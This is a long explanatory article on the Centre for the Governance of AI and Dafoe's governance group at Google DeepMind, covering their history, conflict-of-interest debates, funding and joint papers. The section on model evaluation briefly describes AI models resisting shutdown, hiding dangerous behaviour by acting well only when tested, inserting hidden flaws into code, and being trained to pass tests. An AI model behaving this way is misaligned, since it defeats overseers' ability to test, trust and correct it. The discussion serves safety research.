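# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety and Governance Group and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)

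## Dafoe, GovAI and DeepMind before 2021

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit think tank that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, has a group called Frontier Strategy and Governance that advises the company on much the same questions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI and directed it until 2021, when he left to lead the DeepMind group.

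GovAI has offices in London and Washington, DC, and its executive director is Ben Garfinkel. It researches the security risks and economic effects of general-purpose AI, advises governments and AI companies, and trains newcomers to the field. GovAI says more than a hundred people a year now take part in its full-time fellowships. In late November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 staff, including visiting researchers. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (GovAI, 2026), full-time staff rose from about 30 to 40 during 2025 and spending almost doubled, to $11.9 million. Its institutional donors that year were the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

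The size of Dafoe's group is harder to establish. In early 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and runs a podcast, that his team was "quite small" and worked closely with Google DeepMind's safety, responsibility and policy teams. A Google DeepMind job advert from spring 2026, *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance*, describes the work as writing memos and risk analyses for the company's decision-makers, briefing senior leadership on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), and running strategic projects with other teams. The company prefers candidates who can work in London. Dafoe's title is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance. He probably works under Tom Lue, a vice-president who oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams,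 according to Stanford's *Tom Lue* profile, which does not mention Dafoe.

### The names of Dafoe's group

The group has had at least three names. DeepMind first recruited for it as the Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy & Governance researchers*. The profile *Allan Dafoe*, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists him as that team's lead. By July 2024 Dafoe gave his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and that September Google DeepMind advertised for researchers on the Frontier Safety and Governance Team. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The OECD's profile of a DeepMind researcher, *Lewis Ho*, uses another name, AGI Strategy and Governance, which could refer to Dafoe's group or to a team within it.

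The latest change, from "Safety" to "Strategy", was to the group's name as well as to Dafoe's title, which changed with his promotion to senior director. The group was renamed at some point between the 80,000 Hours interview in early 2025 and March 2026. An advert that a jobs site dated to 23 March 2026 is for a post on the "Frontier Strategy and Governance Team", and Google DeepMind's *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, uses the same name. Neither advert names Dafoe. The evidence that this is his group is his matching title and the wording of the adverts. The March 2026 advert opens with almost the same sentence as the September 2024 one, with "society" in place of "the world".

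The text after that sentence did change. In 2024 the team's work had three parts. The first, frontier safety, included testing models for dangerous capabilities and helping to build the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The 2026 advert mentions neither. Google DeepMind's technical safety team, AGI Safety and Alignment, was already doing some of that work. Its recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, listed developing and implementing the framework among the team's tasks and Dafoe among its leaders. The new name suggests that Dafoe's own group now concentrates on strategy and policy, but this is an inference from two job adverts, and Google DeepMind has not confirmed it in either.

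### From Yale to Oxford

Before working on AI, Dafoe was at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers, reputation and honour as motives for war, and statistical methods for establishing causes, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* profile. He had earlier written a thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes history more than people's choices do. In his version, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours, a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A state or company that declines a useful technology risks losing out to one that adopts it. Someone who holds this view will look for the dangers of AI in rivalry between states and firms as well as in the technology itself.

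In 2016 Dafoe started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to the university, totaling $299,320, for him to lead research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. It also covered Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for a period at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford institute that studied large-scale risks to humanity.

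At the end of 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched its Governance of AI Program, led by Dafoe and FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An FHI newsletter from that winter refers to Dafoe as co-director. By August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), the programme had separate lines of research on China's AI strategy and on how private firms and governments deal with each other over advanced AI. Later that year it became the Center for the Governance of AI, still within FHI. In GovAI's 2018 annual report, Dafoe presented the new name as a sign of growth. The centre then had five full-time researchers.

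Sources disagree about GovAI's age because some count from Dafoe's first research group, at Yale in 2016, and others from the Oxford centre that first bore the name, in 2018. GovAI now uses the 2016 date, and Garfinkel opened the 2025 annual report by saying that the organisation was ten years old. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry gives 2018. GovAI also gave 2018 in its 2021 announcement *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, where a footnote lists the Yale group of 2016 and the Oxford programme of 2017 as predecessors. It seems to have switched to the earlier date after it left Oxford.

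### The 2018 research agenda and Garfinkel's early work

In 2018, when few people worked on AI governance and there was no agreed list of its problems, Dafoe tried to supply one in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. The agenda frames the problem as how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, then lists the questions whose answers might be pivotal and cites what others had published on them.

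It sorts the questions into three fields. The "technical landscape" covers what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, which inputs, such as computing power and talent, drive that improvement, and how hard it will be to make the systems safe. "AI politics" covers how firms, governments, researchers and publics will pursue their interests, and whether competition among them will push developers to cut corners on safety. "Ideal governance" covers what institutions and values people would choose if they could cooperate well enough to choose them. The order matters to the argument because a proposal for an international agency, for example, is of little use if it doesn't account for what is technically possible and what the great powers would accept.

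Garfinkel was one of the researchers who took up these questions. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, wrote with Dafoe from 2018, and joined the Oxford team as a doctoral student in 2019. Their main joint paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examines how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both sides put more resources into a conflict. Earlier work in security studies had asked whether a technology favours one side or the other. In the paper's simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, when both sides have searched a program only a little for software flaws, an attacker who searches more is likely to find one that the defender has missed. As both sides keep searching, the defender eventually finds and repairs nearly all of them. This matters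 for AI because AI could make such searching much easier for both sides.

In much of his other work, he tested claims that people around him took for granted. He examined the classic arguments that advanced AI would cause a catastrophic accident and found that many relied on loosely defined abstractions and toy thought experiments, though he still thought work on AI safety and governance was valuable. In 2020 he studied whether economic history points towards an explosion in growth. He also co-wrote *The Windfall Clause* with Dafoe and four others. It proposed that AI companies, of which DeepMind was an obvious candidate, commit in advance to giving away a substantial part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large.

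### Links with DeepMind before the move

GovAI had contacts at DeepMind at least two years before Dafoe took a job there. In 2019 two DeepMind scientists, Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, gave a public talk in Oxford on fairness in machine learning, as part of a series GovAI organised. GovAI's annual report for 2019 also lists Andrew Trask as a new research affiliate, GovAI's term for members of its network who work elsewhere. A year later GovAI listed DeepMind as Trask's employer.

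The largest joint project was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Dafoe was its first author, and six of his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Teddy Collins (also a GovAI affiliate), Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel. The seventh, Kate Larson, was a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo.

The paper starts from situations in which several parties could all do better by working together but may fail to, such as drivers merging on a motorway or governments negotiating over weapons or the climate. People owe much of their success as a species to solving such problems. Dafoe and his co-authors argued that, as AI systems take part in more and more of human life, researchers should deliberately give them the abilities that cooperation requires and build tools that help people cooperate with each other. A great deal of AI research had gone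 into games such as chess and Go, in which one side wins and the other loses, although most situations in life are not like this.

They divided the problem into four capabilities:

- **Understanding** is the ability to predict what others will do and to work out what they believe and want. A self-driving car needs it to judge whether another driver intends to give way.
- **Communication** lets parties share what they know and intend. It is hard when their interests partly conflict, because each then has a reason to mislead the other.
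- **Commitment** is the ability to make promises and threats that others believe. Two parties may both prefer to keep a bargain and still not strike it, if neither can trust the other to perform.
- **Institutions** are the norms, rules and organisations that make the other three easier, from traffic laws to markets and courts.

Dafoe and his co-authors conceded that each of these can also do harm. A system that understands people well can manipulate them, a credible commitment can back up extortion, and a few firms can collude at everyone else's expense. The case for the research programme therefore depends on whether cooperative abilities do more good than harm overall. Dafoe and his co-authors expected that they would, but they were judging a technology that hardly existed and could not prove it.

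In 2021, *Nature* published a shorter version for general scientific readers, *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*, again with Bachrach and Graepel among Dafoe's co-authors. According to the summary on GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page, they argue that scientists need to rethink AI as "deeply social" because recommendation algorithms and digital assistants already deal with billions of people. The same effort produced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial philanthropic commitment of $15 million. Dafoe co-founded it and became a trustee, and Graepel later joined its board while at Google DeepMind. The foundation set out to run a seminar series and workshops at machine learning conferences, and planned prizes and tournaments for AI systems. It is separate from both GovAI and DeepMind, although people from each helped create the field it funds.

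The rest of GovAI's work with DeepMind in 2020 was on a smaller scale. In GovAI's annual report for 2020, only one other paper by its own researchers has a DeepMind co-author. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, by Trask, Garfinkel, Dafoe and two others, is about the choice people often think they face between using sensitive data and keeping it private. The authors argued that with the right technical and social arrangements, a medical researcher, for example, could learn what a set of patient records shows without being able to use the records for anything else. GovAI also helped to organise two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Graepel and Isaac spoke at the workshop on cooperative AI, and two more DeepMind researchers, Iason Gabriel and Shakir Mohamed, spoke at the one on the wider effects of AI research.

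GovAI also worked with OpenAI, perhaps as closely as with DeepMind. The 2020 annual report lists two affiliates at DeepMind, Collins and Trask, and two at OpenAI, Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe. OpenAI researchers led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI companies could back up their claims about safety with evidence, and nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates. The funders Dafoe thanked in the annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 were foundations and, in 2020, the European Research Council; DeepMind was not among them.

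While he ran GovAI, Dafoe also informally advised Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, on the safety, governance and strategy of AGI. He mentioned this in the 80,000 Hours interview when explaining the move. He thought his advice had influence, but as an outsider he had a limited view of the decisions the company faced and could reach few of the people who made them.

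## GovAI leaves Oxford and Garfinkel succeeds Dafoe, 2021

### The break with the university

GovAI left the University of Oxford because Dafoe moved to DeepMind. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI explained that DeepMind had offered him a senior role and that the university would not let him hold posts at both. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there, so it decided to become an independent non-profit.

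This is GovAI's own account, and it omits the university's reasons and why the centre could not continue under another director. FHI, which had housed GovAI, still had an AI governance team later that year, led by Garfinkel. People could therefore still work on AI governance at Oxford after the centre lost its official status, and GovAI wrote that it had "opted" for independence.

GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit for other reasons, mainly because it expected much less administrative work and more freedom to try new activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so a base at Oxford mattered less than it once had.

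The complaint about administration probably stemmed from a freeze on fundraising and hiring. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had imposed the freeze on it from 2020. GovAI was part of FHI at the time, though its announcement did not mention the freeze. In the annual report for 2021, Garfinkel put hiring and fundraising first among the things that had become more flexible since GovAI left Oxford. Dafoe's job offer prompted the departure, but GovAI might well have left at some point without it.

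EA Forum's entry on GovAI dates its independence to June 2021. The work took several months, and GovAI announced its relaunch that December.

### From co-leader to President

According to the announcement, Dafoe would stay on as "a co-leader of the organisation". By the relaunch, Garfinkel was in charge as Acting Director, while Dafoe, as President, advised the organisation and worked on some of its research projects. GovAI did not explain the change. It may have been a response to worries about Dafoe's two roles, or he may have had less time than he expected.

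Eight other people made up the core team:

- Markus Anderljung was head of policy, Alexis Carlier head of strategy and Anne le Roux operations manager. Garfinkel credited these three with much of the work of the transition.
- Joslyn Barnhart led applied research, and Noemi Dreksler ran surveys.
- Anton Korinek led work on the economics of AI.
- Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford built strategic models.

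Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow. GovAI also listed 18 affiliates. It stayed in the city of Oxford, in the same building as FHI, until it moved its UK office to London in April 2025.

A new advisory board had five members: Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists their jobs as of May 2024. Cotra was a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Ord was a researcher at Oxford. Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. McCauley was an adjunct at RAND, another think tank, and had co-founded a robotics company.

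The board could only advise, because GovAI was not yet a separate legal body. Its fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism (a charity later called Effective Ventures), lent it legal status and handled its administration, and the charity's trustees had legal authority over it. GovAI called the sponsorship temporary, and it lasted until 2024. On its page about governance and conflicts of interest, GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations even though they were "not yet binding". The same page names Dafoe, who no longer ran GovAI, as the board's chair.

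### Garfinkel's titles and background

Garfinkel was a founding member of Dafoe's research group at Yale, which preceded GovAI, and by the relaunch he had spent five years at GovAI and its predecessors. According to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel* page, his doctoral thesis at Oxford was on "the role of economic growth in promoting international security". His May 2021 GovAI report, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, reviewed recent advances in cryptography and considered speculative predictions about their long-term political importance.

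Garfinkel was still Acting Director when he signed the annual report for 2021, and he was Director by May 2024. He probably became Director well before then, because GovAI's undated governance page lists him as Director and Dafoe under his older DeepMind title, Head of Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance. GovAI does not seem to have announced the change. Garfinkel was still Director in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and a year later he signed the next report as Executive Director.

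His authority changed little as his titles changed. According to GovAI's governance page, the Director has the final say on all important decisions except those that belong to the advisory board or the sponsor's trustees.

### The objection to Dafoe's two roles

At the time of the 2021 announcement, GovAI still expected Dafoe to be co-leader. A forum user called ofer argued in a comment under it that having a DeepMind employee help run GovAI would create a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and regulation of AI companies could lower Alphabet's share price. The user quoted a passage from GovAI's research agenda about the legal and other tools a state could use to control AI companies, and asked how Dafoe's new job would affect that part of the agenda.

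In his first version, ofer also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price. He crossed out the word "legally" within 90 minutes, and in January 2022 he retracted the whole claim after looking into who controlled Alphabet. He estimated that its two founders held at most about 27% of the votes, and he now thought it was an open question how far the company acts to maximise its share price.

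The retraction did not change his main point, as he said. A conflict of interest needs only an employer with something to gain or lose from research and an employee who can influence that research. Alphabet could lose money from strict regulation whether or not it had a duty to maximise its share price, and Dafoe would be working for it. The retracted claim would have made the pressure on Dafoe look stronger.

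GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It wrote that most of its policy work so far had been cautious and had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". The examples linked in the comments to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* include *The Windfall Clause*, a review of the US government's means of influencing AI, and a submission to a European Union consultation.

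This was only a partial answer. GovAI had been cautious before Dafoe took the job, so the job cannot explain its caution. But ofer was also worried about what GovAI might avoid doing, and an organisation that rarely judges regulation could keep holding back for a new reason without anyone noticing. GovAI added that its research was starting to produce more concrete advice for policymakers, and it is harder to give such advice without taking a side.

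GovAI had not yet settled how to manage conflicts of interest, but it listed some likely measures. No single sector (industry, policy or academia) would have a majority on its board, and the advisory board it appointed met that condition. People with a clear conflict over a job candidate or research project would stay out of the decision. GovAI also pointed out that most of its collaborators would work for other organisations, so it could not manage them closely. This arrangement limited Dafoe's power over their research, but it also brought in more people with outside interests. The affiliates at the relaunch included William Isaac, Andrew Trask and Tantum Collins, who had all worked at DeepMind in the previous two years.

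### The policy and the ranking example

GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy when it relaunched and later revised it. Under the revised version, GovAI asks team members and affiliates with a moderate conflict to recuse themselves from the decision. If the conflict is strong, it also asks them not to offer opinions or other input that could plausibly bias the decision.

In its reply to ofer, GovAI had given the example of a ranking of how responsibly AI companies were behaving. Dafoe would clearly have a conflict of interest, since his employer would be ranked. He would have one even if GovAI left DeepMind out, because a poor mark for a rival could help DeepMind.

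If GovAI judged the conflict to be moderate, Dafoe could not help decide whether to publish the ranking, but he could still read a draft and argue that its criteria were unfair. If it judged the conflict to be strong, he could not comment on the draft either. Garfinkel, or the advisory board without its chair, would make the decision. The stricter rule seems right here because the choice of criteria could determine which company ranks first.

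A ranking is an easy case, however. GovAI's policy does not define a moderate or a strong conflict, or specify who decides which one applies. The research ofer had asked about is harder to classify, because nearly any study of how to regulate AI companies could affect DeepMind. If GovAI treated all of those conflicts as strong, its President could not have advised it on much of its work. If it treated them as moderate or weaker, he could still comment on research that might cost his employer money. GovAI has not published a list of recusals that would show which course it took.

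Other kinds of influence are outside the policy altogether:

- **Choice of topics.** Recusal applies to decisions. If nobody at GovAI proposes a ranking, perhaps because they expect Dafoe to dislike it, there is no decision for him to stay out of.
- **Informal influence.** Garfinkel had worked with Dafoe for five years and could probably guess his view without asking. A recusal cannot remove what people already know about each other, or a wish to stay on good terms.
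- **Future careers.** A researcher who hopes to work at DeepMind one day has a reason to go easy on it. The policy has no rule about future employers, and such a hope is hard to detect.

Because of these gaps, the policy alone can't show that GovAI's research was free of influence in DeepMind's favour. None of this is evidence that Dafoe or anyone else skewed the research, and the same gaps would exist for an affiliate at OpenAI.

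### Funding

Under its policy, GovAI also does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations, and it promises to refuse any donation that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. The first version of the policy ruled out money from "private companies", and ofer asked whether that included companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet. The later wording, which refers to for-profit organisations, clearly includes them.

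GovAI did not adopt his other suggestions. He wanted it to rule out company money permanently, because even the possibility of a future donation could influence an organisation, but GovAI kept the word "currently" in its policy. He also suggested requiring unanimous board approval for any funder from outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied most of GovAI's early money.

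In 2021 GovAI raised $3.8 million for the coming years. It thanked Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Jaan Tallinn (through the Survival and Flourishing Fund) and a donor who wished to remain anonymous. When ofer asked about the anonymous donor, GovAI said the donor was a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

GovAI has named no AI company among its donors since. Its 2023 donors included the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and many small donors, who together gave over $100,000. In 2024 they included Longview Philanthropy and Frank Batten IV. GovAI also had anonymous donors in both years, and its annual reports do not describe where their money came from. The ban on for-profit donors would not exclude an individual who had become rich from AI shares, although GovAI could still refuse the money under its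 broader promise.

GovAI has depended far more on Open Philanthropy than on any company. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and just over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3 million for general support. A year later GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years. Besides a DeepMind employee, GovAI's advisory board included Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy.

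GovAI saw the risk of relying on so few donors. In its May 2024 report, it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser that year, and in its next report, it planned to do so in 2025.

### Growth under Garfinkel

GovAI grew quickly once governments and companies became more interested in AI policy in 2023. The table shows full-time staff at the end of each year, total spending, and the number of people on GovAI's three-month fellowships.

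| Year | Full-time staff | Spending | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 20 | $3.9 million | 24 |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million | 36 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million | 81 |

The last figure for fellows is uncertain. GovAI gives 81 in the main text of its 2025 annual report, but Garfinkel's introduction has 74.

Staff numbers doubled over these two years while spending tripled. Some of the extra spending in 2025 went on the one-off work of fitting out the London office. Facilities and equipment took about a fifth of the budget that year, up from a tenth in 2024. Independence also added to spending, because GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had done for it.

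Applications for the fellowships grew faster still, from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, so GovAI became harder to get into even as it expanded.

In late November 2026, GovAI still listed Anderljung, Dreksler and Trager as staff, but not the other five colleagues who had started with Garfinkel at the relaunch.

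## Staff who moved and papers written together, from 2021

### Moves between GovAI and Google DeepMind

One of those five, Joslyn Barnhart, now works at Google DeepMind. While at GovAI she was also a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to GovAI's *Joslyn Barnhart* profile. She changed jobs between December 2021, when GovAI announced its new team, and July 2023, when two papers listed Google DeepMind as her employer. She probably joined Dafoe's group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Joslyn Barnhart* profile doesn't list her team, but it describes her work as "frontier AI safety and governance", which matches the group's former name.

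Toby Shevlane had not yet started at GovAI when it relaunched, and he was at Google DeepMind by May 2023, so he can't have spent much more than a year at GovAI. It is unclear which DeepMind team he joined, although Dafoe co-wrote his best-known paper there. GovAI now lists him as an affiliate and as chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company he co-founded.

Lewis Ho was at Google DeepMind by May 2023, and his OECD profile suggests that he works in or near Dafoe's group. But there is no good evidence that he came from GovAI, which did not include him in its team or its affiliates in 2021 and doesn't now.

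Tantum Collins, a GovAI affiliate who worked at DeepMind in 2020, was at Harvard by July 2023 and now runs an organisation called Inherent. Jonas Freund, known as Jonas Schuett until recently, was a policy intern at DeepMind before he joined GovAI's staff. He now leads GovAI's research on how AI companies manage risk.

Some people who link the two organisations have no connection with Dafoe's group. Two GovAI affiliates, William Isaac and Andrew Trask, had jobs at DeepMind before Dafoe arrived. Isaac is Google DeepMind's head of ethics research, and GovAI's *William Isaac* profile lists his earlier role on DeepMind's Ethics and Society team. Trask is a senior research scientist at the company.

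Dafoe's group also hires people from outside GovAI. Lucy Lim, a research scientist in the group, came from NATO and the British civil service, according to INSA's *Lucy Lim* profile, which lists no post at GovAI. Dafoe, Barnhart and Shevlane are the only people known to have moved from GovAI, and of the three, only Dafoe is certain to be a member of the group.

### Where GovAI's fellows and scholars went

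Google DeepMind also hires people who have been through GovAI's training programmes, which include fellowships and year-long posts for research scholars. The table combines the two and shows the employers GovAI named in its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Report | AI companies | Government | Think tanks and other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) | AI Now Institute, RAND, Demos |
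| 2024 | Google DeepMind | EU AI Office, UK technology department, US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety, Demos, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft | UK AI Security Institute, US Senate | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, SafeAI Forum, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Frontier Model Forum |

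Google DeepMind is the only company in all three rows, but GovAI doesn't say how many people each employer hired. A single hire each year would have put the company on the list. GovAI also doesn't name the teams that hired these people, so some or all of them may work outside Dafoe's group. GovAI could probably publish better figures, because it has built a database of what its alumni did next. It has published only one figure from recent data, which is that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

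More GovAI staff left for Anthropic than for Google DeepMind in this period. The 2023 report lists three notable departures, two of them to Anthropic. Anne le Roux became chief of staff to Anthropic's president in early 2023, and Emma Bluemke, who had built up GovAI's fellowships, left to set up new programmes at Anthropic. The third, Lennart Heim, went to RAND and remained affiliated with GovAI. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, worked at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. GovAI's former staff work across the leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, and in the British government.

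### Testing models for extreme risks

Three papers from the summer of 2023 have authors from both organisations. The earliest, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), is about how developers can find out whether a model is dangerous. It starts from the fact that general-purpose models can develop harmful abilities that nobody meant to give them. Ten of the 21 authors were at Google DeepMind, including Shevlane, Ho and Dafoe, and Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at GovAI.

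"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into computer systems, deceive people, help build a weapon or spread copies of itself. Alignment evaluations measure what it is inclined to do, such as resist being shut down or pursue goals its developers did not give it. The paper defined extreme harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on a similar scale.

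They offered a simple rule for combining the two. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations. That evidence is hard to get because a model's stated acceptance of being shut down may not match its behavior when it has a real chance to prevent it. A model that can detect tests could also behave well only during them.

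Under the proposal, a developer would start testing before a large training run. It would examine earlier and smaller models to try to predict what the new one will be able to do, then repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results were worrying, it would delay or pause the run, look for the cause, and then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, it would use the results to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. It would then widen access gradually and keep testing, since users find new ways to use a model and the developer may give it new tools. The developer might also need to run tests before its own programmers use a model, because a coding assistant might be able to insert hidden flaws into the company's software.

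Developers would not be the only judges of their own models. Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and auditors to have access too, and suggested that governments require external audits of highly capable models. They also described how the scheme could fail:

- Nobody may know what to test for. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance.
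- Developers may train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.
- A company that learns from shared results that it is behind a competitor may cut corners on safety to catch up.

Since then, tests for dangerous capabilities have become common. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that work through a computer's command line, calls them "central to understanding AI catastrophic risk" and credits Shevlane and colleagues with a framework for using them. It also cites a 2024 study in which Mary Phuong, one of Shevlane's co-authors, and others tested Google's Gemini models for several dangerous capabilities. *ANCHOR* criticizes both works for examining single abilities in scenarios that researchers have designed. Such tests may not show whether an agent would actually help a malicious user cause harm.

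### Four international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., July 2023) examines which parts of AI governance countries might need to handle together. Three of the 11 authors, Ho, Barnhart and Dafoe, were at Google DeepMind, and one, Robert Trager, was at both GovAI and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Ho and colleagues reasoned that a country's own laws can't fully protect it if models developed elsewhere can cause accidents or help criminals within its borders. Governments may also hesitate to regulate their own companies for fear of falling behind other countries.

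The first of their four models was a Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Experts would assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks and try to reach a consensus. One objection is that they would have little evidence to assess. The IPCC's latest report at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was no comparable body of work on advanced AI. Governments might also politicise the commission, and representing more countries could make agreement harder.

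An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they did. The paper compares it to the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. International standards take a long time to agree, though, and a leading AI model can be out of date within a year. Members could give other countries a reason to join by refusing to import AI from countries without the organisation's certification, just as they can refuse flights from countries that don't meet aviation standards. If the organisation carried out inspections, some governments would worry about exposing state secrets.

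A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that develops or buys advanced AI and provides it to countries that would otherwise lack it. The authors compared it to Gavi, which does this for vaccines. However, a country without reliable internet or trained staff may gain little from access to a model. And if the most useful systems can also do serious harm, distributing them widely would spread the danger.

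The last model, an AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would need access to the best models, but companies might refuse because a participant could copy them. It could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the systems. Both objections concern the interests of companies such as Google DeepMind, which employed three of the authors, but the authors also suggested ways around them, including joint appointments and strict information security.

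Ho and colleagues did not recommend any of the four outright or claim that theirs was the best way to group the tasks. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, now does part of what they proposed for the Commission. GovAI supported the report in 2024, and Stephen Clare, a GovAI affiliate, is lead writer of the next edition. Little of the credit for the report belongs to the paper, because several people had already proposed an international expert panel by 2023. GovAI later studied which parts of AI governance need international action.

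### Regulating frontier AI

The other paper from July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), argued that governments would have to regulate the most capable models because companies' own rules were unlikely to be enough. The same subject had worried ofer, the forum user who objected to Dafoe's two roles. Four of the 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation: Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Freund and Trager. Barnhart and Ho were at Google DeepMind. Dafoe was not an author, though he and Garfinkel gave feedback.

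The authors defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. They gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but a particular ability can appear suddenly. Users may also discover abilities after release that the developer missed.
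- **Deployment safety.** People keep finding ways around safeguards, and the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. A model that writes good advertising can also write propaganda.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less. Others can copy or steal it. Within a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMA model, users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) online without permission.

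If these problems are real, regulating how hospitals or the police use AI is not enough, because a dangerous model may be impossible to control once it reaches users. The authors wanted regulation to begin during development and proposed three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards. Companies would give regulators information about their models, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments would ensure that companies followed the standards, through voluntary certification, fines or a licence to release a model. The authors also considered requiring a licence to train a model, since it could be stolen before release. They thought licences would be too heavy a burden for the AI systems of 2023.

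The proposed safety standards had four parts. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people could control it, and outside experts would check the work. The level of risk would then determine how the developer could release the model. A low-risk model would need no extra restrictions, an uncertain case might call for close monitoring for a year or so, and a model with both dangerous and safe uses would need strong safeguards. If a model posed severe risks that the developer could not reduce, the developer would keep it from the public and consider deleting it. After release, developers would repeat the assessment, perhaps every three months, and change the restrictions if the risk had changed.

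Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation could slow useful research and strengthen the companies that already lead the market. Several authors worked for those companies, and a licence that a large company can easily afford might keep out a smaller rival. But the rules would have restricted Google DeepMind, and the authors suggested subsidies to help smaller firms comply. The paper is some evidence against ofer's fear that GovAI would avoid discussing regulation after Dafoe's move. It can't show whether GovAI would have proposed something stricter without industry co-authors.

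The paper suggested a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had regulated, to stop companies from gaining too much influence over regulators. GovAI's own policy has no rule about future employers. It has less need of one because its researchers can't fine companies or refuse them licences, though some of them advise regulators.

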